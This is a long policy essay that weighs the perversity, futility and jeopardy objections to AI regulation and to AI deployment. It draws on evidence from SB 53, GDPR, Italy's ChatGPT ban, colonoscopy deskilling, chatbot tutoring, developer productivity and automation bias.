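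Dickinson thinks laws that come out of the fearful stage tend to be bad. Legislators can't collect the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good rules. Large companies care far more about the details than voters do, so they shape the rules to suit themselves. American agencies have to follow such slow procedures that they avoid updating old rules. A rule that describes today's technology can also lock in its designs. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and another, Mastodon, said it didn't have the means to comply.

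Dickinson would rely mostly on general law, such as fraud, contract and negligence, which courts adapt case by case. Dickinson does not rule out new laws but thinks they should be rare, modest and general.

General law works well when a harm is limited, somebody can trace it to a company, and the company can pay. The worst AI accidents might meet none of these conditions. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the developer had $200 billion, the developer would pay at most a fifth of the cost, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. Sacks also prefers liability to official approval. There will soon be some evidence from Europe on how well liability works, since the EU's strict product liability rules, as Constantin notes, take effect on 9 December 2026.

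Dickinson's point about ignorance is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but it can also support disclosure. If officials know too little about AI to write good rules, they would learn more if a law made companies publish their safety tests.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks had called the plan Amodei published in November "regulatory capture."

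Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October, about a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected this threshold to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

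That complaint has merit. If the computing power used for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest model when Congress sets the threshold will have used 1/125 as much computing power as the largest model three years later. Start-ups will be able to afford models of that size long before then. But Congress could keep the bill and fix this by raising the threshold regularly or exempting companies with low revenue.

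The charge about motives is less useful. Anthropic might well gain from rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. But it would also have to obey them, and a compulsory wait does the most harm to a company that has a much stronger model ready to use. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a well-designed safety floor can raise both safety and the profits of the companies it covers, so a company's support for a rule isn't evidence that the rule is bad, though it is a good reason to check the draft for clauses that burden competitors without making anyone safer.

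People who want strong regulation worry about capture too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that write their own rules may ask very little of themselves. That kind of capture lowers D, the benefit of the law, while the kind Sacks fears raises C. Tougher rules would address the first kind and narrower rules the second, so a legislator needs to know which kind is meant before deciding what to change. Companies can also use their influence to prevent regulation altogether.

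### What critics predicted for SB 1047

California provides the closest thing to a test of these warnings. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, hire an outside auditor each year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

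A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut models down, and it creates no general duty to prevent disasters. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

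The table sets out the main harms that critics forecast for SB 1047 and whether SB 53 could have caused them.

| Forecast for SB 1047 | What the forecast depended on | Does SB 53 test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California (OpenAI) | The burden of the whole bill | Only weakly, because its burden is much lighter |
| Developers would stop publishing model weights (Meta) | Responsibility for what other people did with modified versions | No, it has no such rule |
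| Start-ups would face legal risks they could not afford (Y Combinator, which invests in them) | The duty of care and the power to sue | No, its main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Universities would lose access to open models (Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist) | The shutdown rule and responsibility for modified versions | No, it has neither |
| The public would feel safe while smaller models remained dangerous (Newsom) | The focus on the largest models | Yes in principle, because it has the same focus |

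Some of these forecasts were doubtful even at the time. Legislators had already amended the shutdown rule so that it did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and the main duties would have applied to a start-up only if it spent $100 million on training a model. Moving to Texas would not have exempted a company that still did business in California.

Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have done the damage its critics predicted, because it never took effect. SB 53 leaves out most of the provisions they objected to, so its record can't prove them right or wrong. It could test Newsom's own prediction that Californians would feel safer than they should, since he signed it with the same computing threshold he had criticised in SB 1047, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

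SB 53 has caused no visible exodus of AI companies in eleven months. Anthropic and OpenAI are still based in San Francisco and still release stronger models, and Epoch AI's capabilities index has kept climbing. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published plan called for, which OpenAI denied. Breaking such a promise would have been embarrassing before SB 53, but now it could also be illegal. No study yet seems to have measured the law's effect on start-ups or on safety, and data on the largest companies would not show whether the law had deterred people from founding small ones.

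The critics may deserve some credit for the mild result. After the veto, Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts whose leaders included Li. SB 53 drew on their report, which recommended transparency. This is close to Merton's case of a prediction that changes the behaviour it describes.

### The apps that disappeared after Europe's data protection law

Researchers have measured losses caused by some other technology laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and obliges companies to protect it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 before the law to 600,000 in the quarter when it took effect.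 About a third of all available apps left the store within a few quarters, and the number of new apps fell by 47 per cent.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3 per cent of usage, so losing them mattered little. The drop in new apps is a bigger concern, because the number that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers apparently couldn't tell beforehand which apps would succeed, so higher costs kept out successful apps as well as failures. Using a model of consumer choice, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. They did not put a value on the privacy people gained. The share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, partly because of an earlier trend.

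The study's weakness is that it has no comparison group. The law applies to any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is. In the following year 42 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 per cent of those from six countries outside the EU. The law may have had worldwide effects, or something else may have been removing apps. Critics of the study suspect Google, which was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about that time, and point out that the number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed.

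The evidence on new apps is stronger. Their number fell by about half in Apple's store as well, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. The decline began before the law took effect, which could mean that developers were anticipating the law or that the app boom was ending. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

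These effects would not be the same size under a law like SB 53. A compliance bill of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but it would put a developer whose app earns $10,000 out of business. However, the finding that success is unpredictable applies to any AI rule that covers small companies, and it strengthens Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ threshold. If nobody can tell which AI start-ups will matter, a rule that halves their number could eventually eliminate about half of the important ones.

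### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy, and lifted the ban at the end of the month. Programmers in neighbouring countries could still use it, so economists could use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to compare them with programmers in Italy.

The first result came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days, then recovered. That figure covers only new software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of about 2.4 per cent. Broader measures of their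 output didn't change significantly, nor did the output of people who listed no organisation.

The economists then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 people over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly, although Italian users resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to do some work on the site in the first two days of the ban. One possible reason is that ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code that they were slow to correct.

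A third study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban through all four weeks of it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 per cent and the use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of the earlier finding.

The four-week study is the better guide to the total loss from the ban, because software projects take longer than four days. It also suggests that the quick recovery in the first paper was limited to releases, and that other work stayed below normal. The conflicting findings about novices remain unresolved, but they may no longer matter because the tools have improved so much since 2023.

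Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. Use of a less detectable route into Tor, an anonymous network, rose by about 9 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they can't say how many people got around the ban.

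Italy's ban on ChatGPT took away, overnight, a tool people were already using. Most AI safety rules would delay the next model and leave people with the ones they have, so nobody's work would be interrupted. The ban is a better guide to emergency withdrawals, such as Anthropic's decision to switch off Mythos and Fable for everybody. Workers could depend much more heavily on such models than Italian programmers did on ChatGPT, so the loss from a sudden withdrawal might now be far greater than 6 per cent. The withdrawal would also be much harder to evade, because a VPN can't reach a model that its owner has turned off.

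### Lives lost to delay

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, people it could have saved will die during any delay in building it. This is central to Bostrom's (2026) argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* about when to build AI far more capable than any human. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary human mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have warned that if anyone builds such a system, everyone will die. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in a passage quoted by Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research.

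The main trade-off is between safety research and deaths in the meantime. Each year of waiting gives researchers time to reduce the danger, but some people now alive will not live to see the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose, much more simply than in Bostrom's models, that superintelligence either kills everyone, with probability p, or saves everyone still alive. Suppose also that a year of research removes a share r of the remaining danger. Another year's wait then improves the average person's chances as long as, approximately,

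r × p > 0.0075 × (1 − p).

The left side is how much danger a year of research removes, and the right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a good outcome.

| Share of the danger removed by a year's research | Waiting stops being worthwhile when the danger falls to |
|---|---|
| 1% | 43% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 64% (as in Gan's main scenario) | 1% |

Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The first two rows show how this can happen when safety research is slow, because people die during the wait while the danger hardly changes. If research is fast, the same reasoning favors waiting until the danger is small. Anyone who uses the argument against a pause therefore has to say how quickly safety research is progressing.

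Bostrom accepts some pauses. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), recommends moving quickly in many cases until the capability exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. That is close to the "surgical" pause from the 2023 debate. He also grants that if researchers found another way to slow ageing, the best date could be later, perhaps by decades, because fewer people would die waiting.

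The largest objection is that the calculation counts only people who are already alive. Future generations would lose little from a delay of a few years but everything from extinction, so including them would justify a much longer wait. Bostrom acknowledged this when he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online. He said he had planned to include that analysis but had left it for future work, and that readers would need it to decide which timing is best overall. In a reply to the paper, Haggstrom calls such arguments for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

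The calculation also gives some support to short delays. About 15 million people die in 90 days. If the danger is 20 per cent, a 90-day wait is worthwhile if it lowers the danger by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The death toll is therefore a strong objection to a decades-long pause that achieves little, but a weak one to three months of useful testing.

### National security

Amodei's security objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. How serious that danger is depends on how much of the lead a rule uses up. If Chinese models are nine months behind, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead, assuming Chinese developers kept working at full speed. If every new generation of models had to wait that long, three or four waits could use up the whole lead.

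But the United States benefits from a lead in AI only if it can keep that lead. A foreign government that stole an American model's weights would catch up at once, however quickly American companies were working, so a rule requiring better protection against theft could strengthen national security even if it slowed development a little. Delaying a model's release also gives foreign developers less to distil.

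*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that weakening safety rules to win the race damages security, because hostile states and terrorists can use the resulting systems too. The argument is most convincing for models whose weights anyone can download, and less so for a system that an American company keeps on its own guarded computers. The security objection to a long, one-sided pause is strongest for these guarded systems.

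### Liberty and the power to enforce a pause

Belrose fears that a worldwide pause could end in tyranny, partly because enforcing it would require more surveillance as training methods improve. At first, inspectors would only have to watch a few enormous data centres, but the same model needs fewer chips each year. If the number halves every year, a system that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search for systems that fit in a small office, and a government that can find every such office can probably find anything else it wants to. The authority enforcing the pause would also have to be strong enough to overrule powerful states, which might leave nobody able to overrule it.

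This is a serious objection to an indefinite pause, but it is much weaker against a short one. Watching the largest data centres for two years would require hardly any surveillance of ordinary people. If a pause also restricted research into more efficient training, dangerous capabilities would spread more slowly to smaller machines, but governments would then be limiting liberty in another way, by policing what scientists may study and publish.

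International inspection doesn't have to mean world government. Nuclear inspectors visit declared sites in many countries without governing any of them, although they can't make a determined state comply. A treaty could set an expiry date, divide its powers among several bodies and let courts review their decisions. These protections might fail, and temporary emergency powers often outlast the emergency.

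The liberty argument against a pause also has to account for what happens without one. A company or government that controlled AI far stronger than anyone else's could have more power over other people than any inspector. Washington also already has considerable power over AI, as the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable showed. The choice is therefore between different concentrations of power, and critics of a pause need to show that its enforcers would be harder to control than the people who would own the technology.

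### The argument from distraction

The remaining objection, the argument from distraction, is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a 2023 *Nature* editorial that made this argument and told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A committee of the British House of Lords also thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee accepted, however, that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

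(People who want a ban on superintelligent AI can use the argument too. They may fear that a mild transparency law will satisfy legislators and leave them less interested in anything stronger.)

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound impressive, this attracts investment and hype, and these distract people from present harms. Each step could be wrong. ChatGPT's success may have caused both the investment and the fear, and greater interest in AI could increase scrutiny of its present faults. The paper takes more seriously the worry that technology executives will talk about distant dangers while resisting regulation now, but it also finds that companies are openly concerned about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

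Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract ordinary people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how large their impact would be.

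The extinction stories made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, readers also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing immediate harm. One result in the second experiment fit the distraction theory. Readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

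This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes people worry less about other things. It is weaker evidence about settings where attention is scarce. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee with one afternoon for AI, or a foundation with one grant to make, has to choose. The participants also read the headlines only once, while the public has been reading them for years.

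*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted. A researcher could test this by checking whether budgets and enforcement for discrimination or consumer protection fall when governments set up programmes on catastrophic risk. Any loss would be smaller where the two kinds of work overlap. For example, a rule that makes companies report serious incidents can help regulators with both.

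## The same three objections made against deploying AI

People blame AI systems already in use for the biased decisions and lost jobs cited in the argument from distraction. Critics who make this kind of objection are warning about the technology instead of the law, and Hirschman's three theses apply easily to it. An AI tool might make people worse at the task it helps them with (perversity), generate a lot of activity without producing more of what anyone wanted (futility), or weaken human control over important decisions (jeopardy).

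Warnings against deploying AI deserve the same scrutiny as warnings against rules. A study that attributes a loss of skill to AI may lack a comparison group, as did the study of apps under Europe's data protection law.

### Doctors who are used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use such a system perform when it is off.

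Four Polish clinics introduced AI in late 2021, then used it on some dates and not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

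| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |
| After, all | 1,382 | 24.0% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. That fall alone would not make the AI perverse, because a clinic could leave it on. Detection with AI would also have to be worse than detection before AI was introduced, and on the raw figures it was, at 25.3 per cent compared with 28.4. If AI caused the whole change, it raised detection by 2.9 points when it was on but lowered it by 6 points through its effect on the doctors, an offset ratio of about 2. However, the difference between detection with AI and detection before it was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so these figures could also be consistent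 with futility.

It is also doubtful that AI caused the whole change. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the drop. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered the rate with AI as well. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

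A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting harm. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost it. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 per cent after they lost it. Given the margin of error, a lasting fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After they lost it, their rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not reliably different from their starting rate, but some of them did very few examinations in that phase.

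The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would make it more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill from using AI only in the Polish study, which is weak support for a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

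### Students who practise with a chatbot

The evidence from schools is stronger because it comes from a randomised experiment. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

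In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, pupils practised with their notes and textbook alone, with an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, or with a version called GPT Tutor. They then took a test without any help. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. This is perversity in the strict sense, since the point of practising is to learn. The researchers think pupils relied too heavily on the chatbot and so learned less from the problems.

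GPT Tutor used the same model, but the researchers built it with advice from teachers and instructed it to give hints instead of answers. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that GPT Tutor's users solved 127 per cent more practice problems than pupils without AI and did about as well as those pupils on the test. Judged by test scores, the redesign removed the harm but added no benefit, which fits Hirschman's futility objection rather than his perversity objection.

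Later work suggests that further redesign can help. In a follow-up described in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, two groups of students used an AI tutor. One group got practice problems in an order that an algorithm adapted to each student's progress, and the other got them in a fixed order. The adapted order raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations, but this comparison can't show whether either group did better than students without a tutor.

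Even an ordinary chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, both times without help. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. The few who simply had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later.

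The time limit probably matters. The undergraduates had a fixed period to fill, so those who saved time on writing could spend it reading. At home, a student can stop working early instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform, found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. The study was not an experiment, but it covers almost three years of ordinary use, while the Turkish study covers four lessons.

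The warning that chatbots harm learning is therefore correct when students use them to get answers without doing the work, but it does not hold for every use of AI in education.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

The futility objection to AI at work is that AI produces a lot of activity but little of value. Software is a good place to test this, because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

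They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on a task. The table shows the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project, and a release is a version packaged for use.

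| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside | All three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The gains shrink because people still have to review, test and release what AI writes. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which writing code takes 36. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, that step takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the developer can produce 30 per cent more releases in the same time. Even if writing code took no time, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56 per cent. These hours are invented, but Demirer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model, in which extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages.

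Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, so most of the increase in coding never becomes an increase in releases. If someone had promised that releases would rise as much as commits, five-sixths of the promised gain would be missing. Still, a team that used to ship ten releases a year would now ship thirteen, which is a large gain by the standards of most new technology. An advertisement that quotes the 180 per cent figure is misleading, and so is a critic who treats the gap between the two figures as proof that the tools achieve nothing.

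The 30 per cent figure is less certain than the figures for code. It leaves out any effect of the agents that work alone, which cannot publish releases themselves. It also averages quite different tools. Among the agents that work alongside developers, Claude Code raised releases by 29 per cent, while the estimates for the other two were close to zero.

A critic could also argue that releases are still the wrong measure, because software is only useful if somebody uses it. The evidence for futility is better here. About 100,000 new apps appeared in Apple's store in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before 2025. Yet the total use of each month's new apps, over their first three months, did not rise in any of the stores for which Demirer and colleagues had figures. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months went up from 79 to 86 per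 cent. But these figures cover only new apps in the stores, so they miss improvements to existing apps and software that companies write for themselves.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one such company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, and the share that undid an earlier change did not rise.

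The developers do not seem to have reached the target by inflating their numbers. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so they were not splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Output barely changed when the order came, but it rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. Other things at the company changed too, so He and colleagues estimate that AI itself raised output to about 1.5 times its old level.

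The flat share of reversals is evidence against the idea that the extra code is mostly junk. It isn't proof of quality, since a fault nobody notices never leads to a reversal, and code that works today can be hard to maintain later. A constant share of a larger total also means more reversals. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limit on what developers could spend on it.

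The doubling is compatible with the 30 per cent because the company counted pull requests, not releases. AI increased the amount of code in both studies, but the GitHub study found that much less of the increase reached the final stage. The company's records suggest that code could get stuck in review, since each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

### Reviewers who defer to the machine

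When an organisation lets AI make or suggest important decisions, it usually promises that a person will check them. European data protection law and the EU's AI Act both rely on this check, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime depends on. The jeopardy objection is that the check will become a formality. This fits even Hirschman's narrow definition of jeopardy, because AI endangers an earlier achievement, the right to have an accountable person decide one's case.

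Human review did decline at the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had written on all changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on changes with no trace of AI.

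Reviewers having too much to read seems to explain these numbers better than deference to AI does. At the company, AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human reviewer as other changes by the same person in the same month, and they received slightly more comments.

Experiments provide better evidence of deference itself, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another experiment, in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them.

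Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The four had experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, and the few studies that found bias among such experts found much less of it. A judge or doctor has more reason to be careful than someone paid by the task, but may also have too little time for each case.

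A deferential reviewer can still be better than none. Suppose a system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A careful reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them leaves 20, and a deferential one who catches 10 per cent leaves 45. But suppose the organisation, trusting the reviewer, buys a cheaper system that makes 100 mistakes. The deferential reviewer then lets 90 through, and the public would have been safer with the original system and no reviewer. This is risk compensation again, and it is the main way adding a human check could do harm.

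Designers can reduce reviewers' deference to the machine by making them record their own judgement before they see the machine's, asking them to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, limiting their caseload, and having someone recheck a sample of approvals. According to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), deciding first reduces over-reliance, but people like and trust systems that require it less. An employer who wants the work done quickly may therefore be tempted to skip this step.

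The harm from blurred responsibility is harder to measure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a person can keep formal authority over a decision while the system shifts attention, confidence and responsibility around them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that neither law nor philosophy has settled who is accountable when an AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient. The worry is reasonable, because the doctor can blame the software and the developer can point out that the doctor made the final decision. But these arguments are about how responsibility works. Estimating the resulting harm would require knowing, for example, how often injured patients go without compensation because each party blames the other.

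### Which of these harms people could repair

The harm to the Turkish pupils was the most specific, and the researchers had a good idea of its cause. Pupils relied on the chatbot for answers, so the designers made it give hints instead. A similar change can partly remedy deference, and a company with too few reviewers can hire more or send them less code.

The colonoscopy result is just as measurable, but nobody knows what to fix. If the doctors became less attentive, clinics could have them practise regularly without AI. If the workload caused the result, they need fewer patients per day. If the patients were different, nothing was wrong with the doctors. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials in which doctors switch between working with and without AI, which could distinguish between these explanations.

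The claim that AI blurs responsibility is still the closest to a general worry. Like the forecasts about SB 1047, it is plausible but untested, and anyone who gives little weight to one for that reason should give little weight to the other. A hospital could make the claim testable by writing down in advance who is responsible for an AI-assisted diagnosis and then counting the disputes.

Repair was also easier because a school can replace its chatbot next term and a clinic can switch its AI off on Monday. Hirschman expected partial success when people take small steps that they can correct. That condition therefore holds for most of the AI now in schools, hospitals and offices, but not for a dangerous model whose weights anyone can download.

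## How often such warnings are right, and what recognising the pattern proves

When a critic says an AI law will backfire, a defender who has read Hirschman can reply that people have said the same about reforms for two centuries. That is true, but it is not obvious what it proves. Hirschman drew a limited conclusion, and Sunstein quotes him as wanting "to establish some presumption" that the standard arguments are frequently faulty.

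His main reason was that critics use these arguments almost routinely against very different reforms. Universal suffrage, poor relief and seat belts have little in common, so it would be surprising if all of them achieved the opposite of their aims. He also thought the arguments appeal to people for reasons unrelated to their truth. A prediction that clever reformers will bring about what they fear makes a satisfying story. The blog post *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013) explains that he believed such arguments borrow force from old myths, such as the story in which the gods punish human pride.

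### A presumption about frequency

Hirschman's presumption is a claim about how often warnings are right. Their accuracy depends on how many reforms backfire and how selective the critics are.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 reforms backfire. If critics warn that all 1,000 will backfire, 5 per cent of their warnings will be right. If they instead warn about only 40 of the 50 that will backfire and 95 of the 950 that won't, 40 of their 135 warnings, or about 30 per cent, will be right.

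A warning that critics would have given about any reform is no evidence that this one will fail or succeed. If half of all reforms backfired, half of these routine warnings would be right, however familiar they sounded. Hirschman didn't measure how often reforms backfire or how often such warnings are right. He thought perverse effects were much rarer than people claim, which is plausible, but he supported this with examples rather than a count.

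Rejecting a warning because it belongs to a familiar type, or because the person giving it has something to gain, is a fallacy. A company that sells chips has an obvious motive to say that export controls will help China's chip industry, but that motive doesn't affect how many chips Chinese factories will produce. Sunstein thinks many people believe in futility and perversity because they want to, yet he still warns against judging a reform by whether companies support it. A motive is a reason to check the evidence and, where there is none, to trust the speaker's word a little less.

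Some evidence suggests that the warnings have become more routine. Faust's *From Invisible Hands to Perversity* (2025) reports that until the 1990s the phrase "unintended consequences" appeared fewer than 100 times in the public statements of each two-year US Congress. It appeared more than 1,000 times in each of the two Congresses between 2007 and 2010. Both parties used it, though conservatives and business representatives seem to have used it most consistently, against progressive reforms.

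The phrase is probably less informative than it used to be, because laws can hardly have become ten times as likely to backfire. Faust thinks part of the increase in its use came from speakers giving a new name to the old perversity argument. Faust doesn't conclude that the argument is false. Its value depends largely on whether the critic has evidence about the particular policy.

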